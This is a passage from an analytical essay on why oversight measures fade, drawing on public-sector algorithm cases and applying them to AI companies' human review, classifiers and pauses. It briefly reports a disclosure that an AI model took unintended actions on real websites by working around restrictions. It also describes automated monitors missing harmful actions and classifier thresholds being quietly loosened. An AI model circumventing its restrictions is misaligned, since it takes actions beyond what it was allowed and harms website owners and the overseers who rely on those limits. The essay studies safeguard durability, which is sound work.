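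*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This suggests that routine human review will lose value as systems improve. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for a reviewer whose job is to stop rare disasters, because stopping one could outweigh spoiling a few ordinary decisions.

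Feedback also helped in the 2026 experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, where an AI adviser that was always wrong persuaded people less than half as often when they learned the right answer after each conversation. When the Allegheny screeners' tool went wrong, they had the correct records one click away. Most reviewers have neither this kind of feedback nor such easy access to correct records.

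One study offers evidence that a scandal can make reviewers more careful. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the second, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it fitted ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, run with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, though civil servants may also just differ from the earlier participants. Repeating the third experiment now would show whether the alertness has worn off, but nobody seems to have done so.

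An institution can test its reviewers by slipping in cases with known errors, much as airports test security staff by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. The tests measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, at little cost. None of the oversight rules in the EU, Colorado or Britain requires such tests.

### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines what happened to American laws that served the general public at the expense of organised interests after the public stopped watching. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Congress later raised rates and brought back special breaks, because every industry still had a reason to ask for its own and few voters noticed. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, leaving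 airlines no one to lobby for the old system, and because airlines built networks that relied on the new one.

Patashnik argues that a reform lasts after it becomes law if it breaks up the groups that would reverse it or gives other groups a reason to defend it. This suggests asking who gains from a rule, whether those people are organised, and what it takes to keep the rule in place.

Two older ideas help explain the timing. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), observed that a rule is hard to pass when its benefits are spread thinly and its costs fall on a small group, because that group will fight harder. A scandal can overcome this opposition for a while. Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), described how public interest in a problem surges, then falls as people realise what a solution would cost. He added that organisations set up during the surge often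 survive it.

Facial recognition bans fit this account. They protect people who will mostly never learn that the software would have misidentified them, and they restrict police departments, which lobby full time. When homicides rose, the police had a new argument against the bans, and the protests of 2020 were over. Oregon's withdrawal also fits, but in the opposite direction. The state built its replacement checklist into statewide screening, so dropping it would now be more disruptive than keeping it.

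The theory explains Australia less well. Welfare groups there were organised, sat on the department's reference group and opposed the return of the penalties, but they had no power to stop the department, and the penalties came back. In 2022 Parliament had given officials discretion over some of the penalties but had not abolished them. Because a pause leaves the law in place, supporters of the penalties only have to wait for the pause to end.

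### Human review in AI companies

The same questions apply to AI companies' safety measures. One is human review, in which a person approves an AI system's actions or reads its output before anyone relies on it. This review protects a scattered public, but the company and its customers bear the cost in every case.

Suppose a company's AI agent asks for approval 2,000 times a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Checking every request would take nearly 17 hours a day, or two full-time reviewers. If requests rise tenfold, the company needs about 21. It could cut each check to five seconds, which would keep the rule in force but remove most of its value. Or an automated monitor could pass on the most suspicious 2% of the original 2,000 requests, which one person could check in 20 minutes, but harmful actions that the monitor missed would go through.

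Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding assistant approved 93% of the actions for which it asked permission, and introduced a mode in which classifiers make many of these decisions. The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, or that people had stopped reading them. Finding out which would require planting errors in the requests to see whether users catch them.

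Human review of individual actions is therefore the measure most likely to fade as AI systems do more work. It will probably last longest where there are few decisions to review, such as whether to release a model, or where a law requires it and somebody checks that the law is followed, which nobody did in the Australian case.

### Filters, classifiers and other automated safeguards

An automated safeguard costs little to run on each case, which should make it last longer than human review. Its main drawback is false positives, which affect paying users. These users are Wilson's small group with a strong grievance. They know when a filter has blocked a harmless request and can complain or switch to a competitor. The people the safeguard protects can't know that an attack failed because a classifier stopped somebody's question about a pathogen.

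Companies therefore have a constant reason to loosen safeguards, and can do so without removing them. A classifier blocks a message when the message's score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts complaints the same day, and the company can truthfully say the safeguard is still in place. Meta's 2025 change was partly of this kind, though Meta announced it. Outsiders would find an unannounced change much harder to detect than the repeal of a city's ban.

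Better accuracy is the main force in the other direction, since fewer customers have a reason to object to a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. A company that reports a cut in false positives, as Anthropic did, could show that it hadn't just made the classifier more lenient by publishing the false positive and false negative rates from the same test before and after the change. The British fraud model is a modest precedent, because the department compares it with a control group and publishes a fairness assessment.

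### Pauses and restrictions

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact as minimal. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

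The suspension protects website owners who may not know they were at risk, and restricts the staff who decided on it. It could also reduce safety, because a model tested on an imitation of the internet may behave differently on the real one, and the company could miss the behaviour that led to the suspension. Staff will therefore have a good reason to want the access back, and they don't need outside approval to restore it.

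By early December the suspension had lasted eight weeks at most, too short a time to judge it. The public cases suggest checking whether the conditions for ending a suspension were announced in advance. Australia's department said beforehand that it would resume penalties only after testing that the process worked as the law required. The Ombudsman had recommended much the same for the unlawful cancellations. Critics still thought the department restarted too soon, but they could quote its own conditions against it. A company can give outsiders a similar standard by publishing the test that must be met before it lifts a restriction.

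A pause can also leave some routes open. Australia's software cancelled 45 more payments under a rule that the first pause had not covered. Suspending internet access for evaluations could likewise miss a tool that a team uses for something else, and the actions Anthropic disclosed happened in both evaluations and internal use.

The restriction is most likely to last if Anthropic builds a test environment realistic enough that staff no longer need the live internet. That would resemble what happened in England, where nobody had to defend withdrawing the grading algorithm once exams returned, because exams were a better way to grade students.

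### How far the comparison reaches companies

These inferences could be wrong for AI companies, which differ from public agencies. Claimants can't switch to a rival benefits office, whereas an AI company can lose customers within weeks. Its safeguards could be less durable because a rival may be more permissive, or more durable because a disaster would drive customers away and might bring lawsuits that a government would not face. Johnson and colleagues found that owners withdrew consumer products faster than government systems, but the speed at which a company gives up a harmful product doesn't show how long it would keep a costly safeguard.

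Companies are also harder to observe than government agencies. Courts, ombudsmen and freedom of information laws produced much of the evidence about Robodebt and Smart Check, while comparable evidence about an AI company usually comes from the company itself. If safeguards faded at the same rate in both sectors, the public would see more cases in government.

The inference about costs holds up best against these objections because it does not depend on who runs the system. Meta and YouTube are companies, and both changed their safeguards when the cost of one kind of error or the supply of reviewers changed. The cases also support the weaker claim that a measure is more likely to last when somebody outside the institution can detect a breach and has a reason to complain. We can't use them to forecast how many months a given safeguard will last, because there are too few of them, reporters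 and researchers noticed them because they were dramatic, and the measures ranged from a city ordinance to a spreadsheet.

The speed of change in AI is harder to allow for. Michigan has applied one rule to much the same kind of decision for 11 years, but an AI company may replace its main model several times in a year. A safeguard designed for one model may not work on the next, so keeping it unchanged could be a mistake. The company's protections last if each new model is protected at least as well as the one before. Outsiders can check this only if the company runs the same tests on both models and publishes the results.
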